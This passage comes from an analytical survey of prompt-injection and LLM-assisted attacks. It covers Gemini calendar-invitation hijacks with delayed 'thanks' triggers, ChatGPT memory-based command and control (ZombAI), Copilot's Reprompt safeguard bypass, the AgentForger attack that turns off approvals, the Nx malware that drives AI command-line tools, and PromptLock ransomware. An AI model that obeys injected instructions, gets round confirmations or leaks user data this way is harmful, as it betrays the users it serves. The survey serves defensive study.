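The other two suggestions suit the email loop but don't protect the shop. The rate limit on calls to the model wouldn't stop the shop attack, which needed no more calls than the request for a watch. A detector for self-replicating prompts would miss the shop message because it doesn't copy itself.

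None of the four restricts what the database tool may do, which is strange, because the researchers' own objection to their demonstration is that real databases have such restrictions.

The researchers tested only plan-and-execute applications, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They chose this design because it is popular, because its plans always include at least one call to the model, and because an application that makes its plans as it goes is harder to secure. They say applications with other designs may also be at risk. The shop demonstration supports that claim better than it supports the point about plans, because the planner produced an ordinary plan. A chatbot with no planner that always sent the customer's words to the SQL writer and ran the result would have been just as exposed.

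### The attack on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the shop attack on a model from 2025 or 2026. Brodt and colleagues, whose 2026 paper shares an author with the original, include the 2024 result in their table without measuring it again. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, a study from the security company Trend Micro, covers related attacks on applications that connect a model to a database. It examines how attackers could commit fraud by exploiting weaknesses in SQL generation, injecting prompts that the application stores, and poisoning vector stores, which are databases searched by meaning. The study concerns weaknesses that an attacker exploits deliberately, not whether the model will find a target without being told what to look for.

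The original message would probably work poorly today. Brodt and colleagues note that any particular jailbreak loses its effect as companies update their models and filters, and this one has been public since at least August 2024. They add that the underlying weakness remains, so a newer jailbreak might still succeed.

The later steps have probably become easier. The 2024 model misread its output format, invented medical records for a shop and overlooked the balance column. A more capable model would be less likely to make those mistakes. Many newer applications also let the model see the result of one action before it chooses the next. Such a model could check which tables exist and whether the database accepts changes, which the shop's model could not do.

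Testers who reran the old message and got a refusal would therefore learn very little about the idea behind it. They would learn more by scoring each of the six steps separately, over many runs and on several applications they hadn't built, and by including a plain request for a discount as a comparison.

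## Calendar invitations that took over Google's assistant

The shop and the email assistant were test systems that Cohen and colleagues had built. A year later, two of the same researchers helped attack a product in public use. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant open the windows in a user's home or stream video of the user to a stranger. The researchers tested the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. Their attacks are scripted chains, like the endless email loop.

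### From the invitation to the context window

The attacker needs the victim's email address and an invitation with instructions in its title. Google Calendar can add every invitation it receives, only those from known senders, or only those the user has responded to. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people never change this setting. Captain (2026) reported in *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* that invitations still often appear on the calendar as soon as they arrive. Restricting them to known senders doesn't protect against an attacker the victim knows, such as a spouse or a colleague.

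The title has no effect until the user asks the assistant about upcoming events. Gemini's assistants consist of several agents, each with tools for one service, such as Calendar, Gmail or Google Home. A main model, the orchestrator, reads the user's request, plans the work and calls the agents. When the user asks about the week's events, the orchestrator calls the Calendar agent, which returns a list of titles. The attacker's title enters the orchestrator's context window as part of that list.

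Google had taken precautions against this kind of attack. Only the orchestrator can call an agent, so the Calendar agent can't start the one that controls the user's home. Each agent also keeps its context private and passes only its output to the orchestrator. But the Calendar agent's output is the list of titles, which includes the attacker's text. In the demonstrations, the title begins by imitating the end of the calendar data, so the rest looks like instructions. If the orchestrator follows them, it can call any other agent with the user's permissions.

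Brodt and colleagues call this on-device lateral movement. In one form, a compromised orchestrator triggers another agent in the same application. In the other, the assistant uses its permissions on the phone to start a separate app. The Morris II worm, by contrast, moved from one user's email assistant to another's.

### Waiting for a "thank you"

Gemini had one more safeguard, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger found in November 2023. His Embrace The Red blog post *Google Gemini* explains that when Gemini read untrusted content, it would still call its tools for flights and hotels, but not the one that opens the user's emails and documents. This restriction lasted only one turn of the conversation. Rehberger wrote an email asking Gemini to wait for the user's next request and then search the user's files for a document about cats. Gemini summarised the email without opening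 any files, but on the next request it found the document and printed it.

He reported this to Google that month. The harm was limited at the time because Google had closed a known route for sending the data out. He warned that the impact would be high if another route appeared or if Gemini gained tools that could change things.

Most of the invitation titles written by Nassi and colleagues tell the assistant to do nothing until the user types "thanks" or a similar word. For example, the user asks about the week, reads an ordinary list of events and thanks the assistant, which then turns on the boiler. In two of the titles, almost any English word triggers the instructions. The user's reply starts a new turn, in which the restriction no longer applies, and makes the tool call look as if the user had just requested it.

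Delayed triggering also gets around the protection of a fixed plan like ReWOO's, as Brodt and colleagues describe. The user's next message can start a new plan, and the planner then reads the earlier conversation, including the title of the attacker's invitation.

Nassi and colleagues call the result a "1/2-click" attack. It requires a user action, but one that many people take several times a day.

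### Fourteen scenarios in five classes

The study groups its scenarios by how far the attack gets from the text that started it.

| Class | What the attack does | Scenarios, with risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes the assistant's answers in one conversation | Toxic content (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Saves false information for later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
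| Tool misuse | Uses other tools of the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Makes the orchestrator call a different agent | Opening windows (critical), starting the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Starts another app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), video through Zoom (critical), stealing meeting titles (very high), stealing emails (critical), a worm (critical) |

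The researchers demonstrated 11 of these. They infer phishing from the spam demonstration, in which the assistant recommended a link of the attacker's choice, and the worm from the theft of emails. The nine outcomes that Nassi, Cohen and Yair list on their project page include neither phishing nor the worm.

They rely on Rehberger's work for disinformation. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a document about Einstein with hidden instructions to save false facts about the user. Gemini's summary ended by offering more about Einstein. If the user accepted, Gemini stored the false facts. When Rehberger later asked Gemini his age, it repeated one of them. Google rated both the likelihood and impact of the problem as low.

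Most of the scenarios needed no jailbreak in the usual sense, because they involved normal tasks for a home assistant, such as turning on a boiler. The clearest exception was the toxic content test, in which Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis followed by abuse.

The attacks on other apps worked only on Android, where Gemini has an agent that can open links. Opening a link to a Zoom meeting started the app and streamed the user's video to the attacker. Opening a link to the attacker's website revealed the user's rough location, because the browser's request included the phone's IP address.

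The attacker used two invitations to steal meeting titles. The first made the assistant add a web address containing the titles of the day's events to its answer. The second made it open that address when the user said thanks. The attacker's server then logged a request containing the titles of six meetings. Between the two steps, the data was stored in the conversation, as the shop model's list of possible harms was stored in its reply.

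### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cybersecurity risks in cars. They rate the financial, operational, safety and privacy damage of each scenario from negligible to critical, and take the highest of the four ratings as the impact. Opening the windows is rated critical because someone could photograph the user at home. The risk of burglary alone would make it only severe.

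The likelihood is an average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The values that the researchers describe for nearly every scenario are:

- equipment: 3, because a laptop is enough
- expertise: 2, for someone with a computing degree
- window of opportunity: 3, because the attack can happen at any time
- knowledge: 2, for the victim's email address
- preparation time: 3, for less than a day
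- user interaction: 2, for a frequent action such as asking about meetings

The average is 15/6 = 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". Phishing scores 0 for interaction because the victim has to type in their details, so it is rated only "likely". A matrix then combines impact and likelihood into a risk level.

Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) are rated high, very high or critical, but the paper gives the share as 73%. That figure may come from a different count, because the abstract of the 2025 CODE BLUE conference talk *Invitation Is All You Need!* mentions 15 exploits, and 11 out of 15 would be 73%.

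The share doesn't depend much on the exact scores. If the average fell a little below 2.4, the four "critical" ratings would drop to "very high", but the same ten scenarios would still be rated "high" or above. The word "likely" is a bigger problem, because the six scores measure how easy an attack is to attempt, not how often it works. The researchers recorded videos of their attacks but report no success rates.

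They also rated the risk again on the assumption that an assistant had five defences:

- separate contexts for the agents
- limits on how many agents or tools one inference can call
- simple rules for spotting abnormal inputs and outputs
- a comparison of what the assistant would do with and without the outside content
- user confirmation for actions that involve outside content

The researchers estimate that their proposed defences would lower six scenarios to medium, four to low and four to very low, but they didn't test this. They assume that an attacker would then need an AI expert, a cluster of graphics processors, details of the defences and months of work. The new average of the six scores is about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any score would push the average over the limit and raise all six medium ratings to high.

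Gemini also had part of this protection already, since its agents had separate contexts and couldn't call one another. The attacks succeeded because the Calendar agent's output still reached the orchestrator. A limit on calls per inference wouldn't stop a delayed attack either, because the harmful call comes in a later inference. To address the delay, Rehberger recommends that the user confirm every sensitive tool call once untrusted text has entered a conversation.

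### Google's fixes and later attacks

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy defences. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published that June, describes five layers:

- classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files
- reminders to the model to keep to the user's task
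- removal of suspicious links and external images
- user confirmation for risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event
- notices telling users when a defence has stopped something

Nassi and colleagues write that these defences were either missing or ineffective when they ran their attacks. In a statement printed in their paper, Google says it strengthened the confirmations, the link checks and the classifiers for all users before publication. Google also reran the original prompts and many variations, and found that the defences held. The researchers don't report retesting the defences themselves. Google's statement calls their scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

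In January 2026, after those fixes, the security company Miggo published another invitation attack, which hid its instructions in an event's description. According to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), when the user asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised their private meetings and wrote the summary into a new event. In many companies' calendars the attacker could see that event, while the user received a harmless answer. Google has since fixed this too.

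Miggo's attack used only the calendar. Google had given deleting an event as an example of a risky action, but creating one apparently didn't trigger a confirmation. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports that the attack worked despite the changes Google made after the 2025 study, and that its instructions looked like ordinary language. Google's defences weren't exactly the ones Nassi and colleagues had rated, but the result still makes their assumption about months of work and a cluster of processors look optimistic.

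SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, found a way to attack Gemini through phone notifications. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the attack got users to approve requests they couldn't read or hear, which makes asking for confirmation a weaker defence. SafeBreach reported the attack in August 2025, and Google mitigated it that November with better classifiers. In a later post, Google writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

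### Who chose the steps?

Unlike in the shop attack (the APwT), where the model chose the harmful action, the researchers chose nearly everything in the invitation attacks. They put the agent to call, the action to perform and the words that would trigger it in the invitation's title. The model made only small decisions, such as which calendar event to delete when the instruction was to delete a random one. Brodt and colleagues therefore record no reconnaissance for this study.

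The researchers gained control over the result by writing the script themselves. The shop message's outcome varied, so a burglar who wants a window open couldn't rely on that kind of attack. The script also avoids the mistakes the shop's model made, because the assistant doesn't have to work out what is valuable or which tools it has. The success rate of both attacks is unknown, so the evidence that the scripted attack is more reliable is that the researchers could specify each effect in advance and then film it in a real product.

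However, these attacks depend on the design of one assistant. The titles imitate the way Gemini marks calendar data, and several contain what look like the names of its internal functions. The researchers don't explain how they learned these names, and their likelihood score doesn't account for that knowledge or the time it took to acquire. The same title would probably do nothing in an assistant with different tools, or in a home without internet-connected windows. Google could also disrupt all of these attacks by changing one product, whereas no single company could fix every application that a general message like the one in the shop attack might reach.

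That dependence limits the attacker less when many people use the same product, because once an invitation title works, attacking another person takes only another invitation. Nassi and colleagues also expect attackers to stop choosing victims individually, for example by hiding instructions in the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps. Gemini would read the name when someone nearby asked for a place to eat. The attacker would still need to know which tools Gemini had.

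## Attacks whose next instructions come from the attacker's server

An attacker who doesn't know which tools an assistant has can find out after getting in, as long as the assistant reports back and accepts further instructions. Conventional malware does this through a command-and-control channel, which carries new instructions to a compromised machine. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers built such channels into ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and OpenAI's Workspace Agents. Like the attack on the shop's chatbot (the APwT), these attacks can adapt while they run, but a person outside the application can choose their later steps.

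Brodt and colleagues set two conditions for command and control in an LLM application. The injected instructions must persist, because otherwise nothing makes the application fetch further instructions, and the application must fetch untrusted data from the internet. They found a command-and-control channel in only two of their 36 cases, the attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot. The attack on Workspace Agents came after their review.

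They also distinguish two forms of persistence. In the retrieval-dependent form, the instructions are in stored content, such as a calendar invitation or an old email, and take effect only when the application retrieves that content. In the retrieval-independent form, the instructions are in the application's long-term memory, which it adds to every conversation. The ChatGPT attack used long-term memory. The Copilot attack relied on an open session and the Workspace Agents attack on a schedule, so neither fits neatly into either form.

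### ChatGPT and the numbered GitHub pages

ChatGPT's memory feature saves notes about the user for later conversations. In September 2024, the Embrace The Red blog post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* showed that a web page could make ChatGPT save an instruction to send the attacker everything the user typed and every reply. ChatGPT sent the text by loading an image from the attacker's server, with the text in the image's address. OpenAI fixed the macOS app that month by blocking this way of sending data, but web pages could still write to the memory. Rehberger, the blog's author, had reported that problem in May, and OpenAI had closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security one.

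By early October, Rehberger had used the same weakness to build "ZombAI", a way to control ChatGPT remotely. He showed it at the Black Hat Europe conference later that year. In the demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, the user asks ChatGPT to look at a GitHub issue, a page where programmers discuss a problem with their code. The text on the page makes ChatGPT save a memory. From then on, whenever the user starts a conversation or says hello, ChatGPT opens another GitHub issue and follows the instructions there. Rehberger had planned for ChatGPT to check that issue once a day but made the checks more frequent for the demonstration.

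ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already visited, so returning to the same address would have produced old instructions. Rehberger therefore had ChatGPT store a number in its memory, increase it at each check, and use it to determine which issue to open next. The shop attack kept its intermediate results in the model's reply, whereas this attack kept them in the memory feature, so they persisted from one conversation to the next.

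The new instructions changed the user's stored name and added other false facts. Another made ChatGPT draw a picture of the user that reflected the false memories. The operator could therefore use ChatGPT's built-in tools as well as its memory.

Getting data out was harder. OpenAI's check on web addresses allowed GitHub, but only Microsoft, GitHub's owner, can read GitHub's records of page requests. Rehberger needed a site that passed the check, accepted data in a web address and let him read its records. Microsoft's cloud storage met all three conditions. Anyone can open an account there and see the requests that account receives.

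In principle, the attack threatened anyone who used ChatGPT's memory and let it read web pages. OpenAI was slow to block the routes for sending stolen data out. In August 2025, Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* reported that the cloud storage route still worked. By then an attacker could also take the user's recent chat history, which ChatGPT had started to include in its context window. Rehberger had asked OpenAI several times about a fix and had received no answer when he published, although he had noticed changes to the address check. Tenable's *HackedGPT* described further ways to persist in ChatGPT and steal data from it when it ran GPT-5. SecurityWeek reports that Tenable's researchers could still inject memories and got past the address check with links that went through Bing.

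Rehberger had used nearly the same name for a different demonstration in October 2024. Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* concerns Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic tool that lets a model operate a computer. Injected text led the model to run conventional malware, which opened the channel to the attacker's server. Brodt and colleagues don't count such cases as command and control through prompts, because the LLM provides only the way in.

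### A link that kept Copilot talking

Varonis' *Reprompt* (January 2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The victim clicks a link to the genuine Copilot website. As on many AI sites, the link can include a prompt that the site submits as soon as the page loads, and in this attack the attacker has written that prompt. The text arrives as if it were the user's own request, so a defence that distrusts only retrieved content would miss it.

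Copilot had two safeguards against leaking data. It usually refused to open a web address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive details from the address before opening it. Varonis overcame the refusal by presenting the task as a puzzle that required looking at a picture. Copilot removed sensitive details only on the first attempt, so the researchers told it to do everything twice. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot deleted the phrase on the first attempt and sent it on the second.

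The remaining instructions came from the researchers' server. Each time Copilot opened an address there, the server replied with another instruction, and Copilot put the answer into the next address it opened. A single request could therefore send stolen data and fetch the next instruction, whereas ZombAI needed separate sites for instructions and data. In the published sequence, Copilot sent the user's name, local time and location, then everything it had learned about the user, and finally a summary of their last conversation.

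The attack stored nothing in Copilot's memory. It used the victim's logged-in session and continued after the victim closed the chat, though Varonis doesn't report for how long. Brodt and colleagues call this session-scoped persistence. It lasts beyond a single inference but doesn't meet their own description of persistence as a foothold across different sessions. Once the session expired, the attacker would presumably need another click.

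Microsoft had fixed the problem by the time Varonis published. Varonis reports that Reprompt didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, although Brodt and colleagues list it among attacks on enterprise tools.

### An agent built for the attacker

OpenAI's Workspace Agents can work across a company's email, chat and file storage, and can run on a schedule. An employee creates one by describing it to a builder, which is itself an LLM application. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* showed that a link could contain the description, and that the builder would submit it as soon as the page loaded. One click on a phishing link therefore produced a working agent. Zenity Labs calls this a form of cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a link makes a logged-in user's browser do something the user never intended.

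The victim had to be logged into ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents and have connected at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack. No new permission screen appeared because the victim had already approved the connection. The link contained instructions for the builder to attach every connected service, turn off approvals, set up a schedule and publish the agent.

Workspace Agents normally ask the user to confirm before they send an email or change anything. The builder could change that setting, and it followed instructions in the attacker's text to turn confirmation off. It then ran the agent in preview mode, which acted on the victim's real accounts. User confirmation, one of Google's defences against the calendar attacks, therefore gave no protection here.

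The agent persisted through its own standing instructions and a set of hourly schedules, offset so that it ran every five minutes, or up to 288 times a day. On each run it searched the victim's Outlook inbox for emails from the attacker with a preset word in the subject line, carried out the tasks in them and emailed back the results. The attacker needed an email account but no server.

In Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2*, the researchers asked the agent to map the organisation, and it returned a report on people, roles, chat channels and current projects. When they asked for anything important in the company's files and email, it found the terms of a planned acquisition, a board presentation about missed revenue and job cuts, and a list of employees with their pay. It also found passwords in Slack messages and used the victim's Teams account to send colleagues a link to a fake login page.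 The researchers framed the password search as a graded exercise in protecting data, which suggests that a plain request might not have worked, but they don't report trying one.

They write that the victim has no indication of any of this. That seems too strong, since the attacker's emails arrived in the victim's inbox and the results went out from the victim's account. An attentive employee might have noticed either.

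Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026 and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June, more than six weeks before the public announcement. Before the fix, any organisation using Workspace Agents was exposed, according to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026). TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that nobody had detected any abuse.

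According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, OpenAI's fix removed the part of the link that carried the instructions. This doesn't address a second cause Zenity Labs had identified, which was that written instructions could change the builder's approval settings. If attackers found another way to get text into the builder, they might be able to turn off approvals again.

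### What the first message reveals

Inspecting the text that starts one of these attacks won't reveal the request for the passwords or the pay list, because the attacker hasn't sent it yet. Varonis makes this point about Reprompt, where the server supplied the later requests. It also applies to the memory that ZombAI planted and to the link that built the Workspace agent.

The first message may still look suspicious. The Reprompt link contained an instruction for Copilot to keep obeying whatever an outside address returned, and the AgentForger link contained a request for an agent that took orders from a stranger. A person who read either would probably be alarmed, even without being able to tell what the attacker wanted. Such messages are harder for an automatic filter to recognize as attacks, because people have good reasons to ask an assistant to follow instructions on a web page, such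 as to install software.

Scanning the destination in advance doesn't solve the problem either, because Rehberger could write the next GitHub issue, with new instructions, after the scan.

Defenders therefore have to check every later instruction and every outgoing request. Copilot's protection failed because it didn't do this, and Varonis recommends that safeguards stay in force through repeated actions and follow-up requests. Investigators also need records of the later exchanges to work out what the attacker took, since a malicious link in an old email shows only how the attacker got in. In Reprompt's case, those records were presumably on Microsoft's servers, because the attack continued after the victim closed the tab.

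### Orders in the form of goals

Traditional malware operators send exact commands. With an LLM application, an attacker can describe the result they want and leave the method to the model. Zenity Labs, for example, asked for "anything important", and the model selected which documents fit that description.

Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* describes how Rehberger took this further in March 2026 with a server that controls several hijacked agents at once. He took over three agents, OpenClaw, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw, through an email, a document and a web page. OpenClaw reads a file of standing tasks every 30 minutes by default, and the injected text added a task to that file telling the agent to visit Rehberger's server. He could then ask an agent to examine the computer it was running on and write a summary, without specifying the commands to run.

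Some agents followed only part of the attacker's instructions, and one eventually stopped following them. Another discovered the added task when it summarised its notes for the day. Rehberger therefore expects attackers to lose exact control over what happens. He recommends isolating such agents, logging their prompts and having a way to shut them down at once, but reports no fix that would stop the injections.

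### A remote operator or the model's own choice

An operator who sees the results can correct the model's mistakes. For example, an operator who read the shop model's list of assets could have sent a second message asking about the customers' balances, which the model had left out. An operator can also learn who approves payments before writing the fraudulent request.

None of the three demonstrations clearly shows an operator changing plans in this way. Reprompt's published stages are a fixed sequence, and Rehberger's instructions to ChatGPT didn't depend on anything it had sent back. Zenity Labs doesn't explain whether the map of the organisation influenced its later tasks. Still, an operator who can read a report can very likely write a different instruction afterwards.

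The price of this control is a channel that defenders can find and cut.

| Attack | How new instructions arrived | How data left | What could cut the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZombAI | Numbered GitHub issues | Requests to a cloud storage account | Removing the issues, or deleting the planted memory |
| Reprompt | Replies from the attacker's server | Requests to the same server | Blocking requests to unknown sites |
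| AgentForger | Emails to the victim's inbox | Emails from the victim's account | Blocking the attacker's address, or deleting the agent |
| Shop chatbot (APwT) | None after the first message | The price cut needed no data to leave | There was no channel |

A channel also gives defenders back some of the advantage they had in the 2011 kill chain, because attackers need somewhere to send the data, and changing servers or accounts takes more work than rewording a prompt. Attackers can reduce that advantage by hiding the channel in services that a company can't easily block, as Rehberger did with GitHub and Microsoft's storage and Zenity Labs did with the victim's own email.

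Cutting the channel may also leave part of the attack in place. OpenAI's September 2024 fix blocked one way of sending data out, but web pages could still plant instructions in the memory, so Rehberger needed only another way to send data out. An agent that loses contact with its operator may also continue with the last task it received.

A model that chooses its own next steps doesn't need to contact the attacker until it has to send data out, and some kinds of harm never require that. For example, blocking every outgoing request from the shop's chatbot wouldn't have prevented the price cut. But the attacker had to accept whatever the model chose, even deleting a user instead of giving a discount. An attacker with thousands of victims might accept that, because sending everyone the same message takes far less effort than reading and answering thousands of reports.

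Attackers can also combine the two approaches. Rehberger expects compromised agents to work alone for long periods and contact the attacker's server only occasionally. The attacker could still correct an agent's bad choice, but later than if the agent checked in every five minutes. Defenders would have fewer exchanges to detect.

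## Malware that asked an AI model to find the valuable files

An attack has to find something worth stealing or damaging. The model in the shop attack (the APwT) did this poorly, but only one run was printed. Two cases from August 2025, in which conventional malware used a model for the search, provide more evidence. One involved hundreds of real victims, and the other was a laboratory test with repeated, scored runs.

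### The Nx compromise

Nx is a tool that JavaScript programmers use to build their software. They download it about 4.6 million times a week from npm, a public registry of code packages, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). In *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' post-mortem, Strumpflohner explains that an attacker exploited a flaw in one of Nx's automated workflows to steal the project's token for publishing to npm. On 26 August the attacker published malicious versions of Nx and several related packages.

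npm removed the main package after about four hours and two lesser packages the next morning, according to the maintainers' security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025). The malicious versions contained a script that ran automatically on installation. Some victims had never chosen to install Nx, but an extension in their code editor had downloaded the latest version just to check its number.

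The script worked only on Linux and macOS, according to *s1ngularity* (2025), a report by the cloud security company Wiz. Its ordinary code collected the victim's GitHub token, npm credentials and environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords for other services. It then posted them in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

The script also checked for three AI command-line assistants, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q, which can search files and run commands with the user's permissions. If it found one, it started the assistant with approval requests turned off and prompted it for a list of file paths. The script then used the list to decide which extra files to upload.

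### Four versions of the request

The attacker kept changing the prompt over about two hours. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, examined 11 of the 19 malicious package versions and found four prompts:

- a search of named folders for files whose names suggest cryptocurrency wallets, keys or passwords
- a search for text files that might be of interest, with a claim that the model was an authorised security tester
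- a plain file search for configuration files, without that claim
- a similar search that left out source code and stressed files containing settings

The attacker had already listed the file names to look for in the first prompt, so the model had very little to decide. An ordinary search command could have used the same patterns, and when McCarty gave the prompt to Gemini, it wrote such a command. The later prompts left more to the model but still specified types of file. They also instructed it not to read the contents except to confirm that a file was plain text, so it had to judge files mainly by their names and locations. None of the prompts included an instruction to rank the files by value.

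Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that the attacker used AI because it is flexible and unfamiliar, and so might escape detection. Using AI also made this step less reliable, because it required a working assistant, a model that complied with the request and a useful answer.

### How often the assistants complied

At least 1,700 users had secrets leaked, and Wiz collected data from over a thousand of them. About half had at least one of the three assistants, most often Claude. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, found one of the assistants on only 33% of the systems it analysed.

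Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests that Wiz examined, and Gemini refused less often. But almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because, by default, Gemini couldn't access files outside its working folder. Other runs failed because the user's account had no credit or the login didn't work. In many other runs, the assistant searched only the folder containing Nx, so the script uploaded 14 or 15 harmless Nx files.

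GitGuardian counted 366 systems on which the script tried to use an assistant, and the assistant wrote the requested list on 95 of them (26%). GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to refusals, though Wiz's breakdown suggests that folder limits and broken setups were also important. Wiz says the AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases overall, but doesn't make clear whether those cases include machines that had no assistant.

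McCarty also ran the four prompts himself, with these success rates:

| Prompt | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets and keys in named folders | 0% | 100% |
| Text files, with the claim of authorised testing | 100% | 50% |
| Configuration files, as a plain search | 20% | 0% |
| Settings files, without source code | 50% | 50% |

These were informal tests on one Mac, with ten or fewer runs where he reports the number of runs. Still, they show that small changes in wording could turn a refusal into full cooperation, and that wording that worked on one assistant could fail on the other.

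McCarty's and Wiz's evidence conflicts on whether the claim of authorised testing worked. Claude accepted it every time for McCarty, but Wiz found that it led to refusals on victims' machines. Wiz's evidence should count for more because it comes from the attack itself. The attacker dropped the claim 23 minutes after the version in which McCarty found it, and McCarty thinks the attacker was testing the prompts on victims during the attack.

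In McCarty's table, "success" also means only that the assistant wrote a list. Claude's list for the second prompt had 181,071 entries and one of Gemini's had about 408,000, so a thief would still have to find the valuable files among them.

### What the AI step added to the theft

Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the more than 20,000 files that the AI step had picked out. The whole attack leaked over 2,000 verified secrets, so the AI step accounts for less than 5% of them and ordinary code for the rest. GitGuardian found 2,349 secrets, of which just over 1,100 were still valid, which would put the AI step's share at about 9% at most.

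Most of the secrets from the AI step were keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, although the first prompt mainly targeted wallets.

The attackers caused further damage without the assistants. On 28 August they made victims' private repositories public, using GitHub tokens that the malware's ordinary code had stolen. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories and GitGuardian counted 10,767. GitGuardian found 82,901 more secrets in them, including 11,168 that still worked.

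GitHub later revoked most of the stolen tokens, leaving about 5% valid. The Nx maintainers no longer use a stored token for publishing, and someone must now approve each release by hand.

*s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) calls the Nx attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and theft. Gooding and colleagues call it one of the first. It deserves to be recorded as an early case, but it would have been nearly as harmful without the AI step.

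### Ransomware that writes its own code

Ransomware encrypts or steals a victim's files and demands money. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from New York University (NYU) that gives a model far more to do than the Nx script did. The prototype contains written instructions in place of most of the finished attack code. It sends them to a model one task at a time, and the model writes short scripts in the Lua language, which the prototype runs on the victim's computer. If a script fails, the model reads the log and suggests a correction.

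The attack has four phases:

- Reconnaissance: collect details of the computer and list the files in the user's home folder
- Leverage: choose the sensitive files from that list and read them
- Launch: decide whether to steal, encrypt or destroy the chosen files, then do it
- Notification: write a ransom note that refers to the victim's own files

Raz and colleagues tested the malware on a virtual Windows PC, a virtual company server and a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that stood in for an industrial controller. For each environment, they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files, with ten sensitive files in each set. They used two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. Both have open weights, meaning that anyone can download them and run them privately. An attacker who does so has no account that a provider could close.

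The researchers worded each request as a legitimate task, without using a jailbreak, and never showed the model the whole plan. The larger model still often refused to write code that would read the sensitive files. It completed that task in only 10 to 40% of runs, depending on the environment, compared with 90 to 100% for the smaller model.

Such a refusal made the ransom note less personal but didn't otherwise hinder the attack, because the encryption code needed only the list of files. In one run on the company server, the larger model refused to read the files, but the program still encrypted nine of the ten.

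### How well the models chose files

Both models' code listed at least 98% of the files in every environment, but choosing the sensitive ones was harder. The table gives the average share of the ten sensitive files that each model identified.

| Environment | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% | 83% |
| Company server | 72% | 78% |
| Industrial controller | 38% | 48% |
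| All three | 63% | 69% |

(The paper also gives success rates of 70 to 100% for this step. It defines success there as finding all ten files, which doesn't fit these averages.)

Raz and colleagues attribute the low scores on the controller to the kind of files it holds. A configuration file may matter only because a machine stops without it, so its value is less obvious than that of a list of passwords. A model might have to read such a file and work out what it does, but this step of the prototype used only the list of files.

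The scores probably overstate the models' ability. Many of the sensitive files, such as a tax return, a list of the family's social security numbers and an export of passwords, had names that made their contents obvious. A simple keyword search might have found most of them, but the researchers don't report trying one. They also don't report how many harmless files the models chose by mistake, and a model that selected every file on the computer would have scored 100%.

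In the launch phase, the models nearly always made the choices the researchers considered right, which were to steal from the personal computer, encrypt the server and destroy the controller's files. The only exception was one run in which the smaller model chose both theft and encryption for the server. This is a modest test of judgement because the researchers supplied the three options in advance, whereas the shop's model had to think of the harmful actions itself.

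The larger model successfully carried out the chosen attack in 70% of runs for theft, 90% for encryption and 100% for destruction. The smaller model succeeded in 50%, 80% and 90%, but its encryption code followed the specified method in only one of the eight successful runs. The attacker could allow for most of the errors when decrypting, though the researchers warn that in rare cases an error could leave files unrecoverable even if the victim paid.

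A full run used about 23,000 tokens, which the researchers price at about $0.70 with a commercial model. They assume the attacker already has access to the victim's computer. The prototype doesn't break in, spread to other machines or try to evade security software, so the attack is automatic only after the attacker has gained access.

### A prototype mistaken for a criminal's work

The NYU team uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal, a Google site that scans suspicious files, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. The security company ESET found it there, named it PromptLock and announced it in late August as the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET (2025) said at the time that it considered PromptLock a proof of concept and had not seen it used in attacks.

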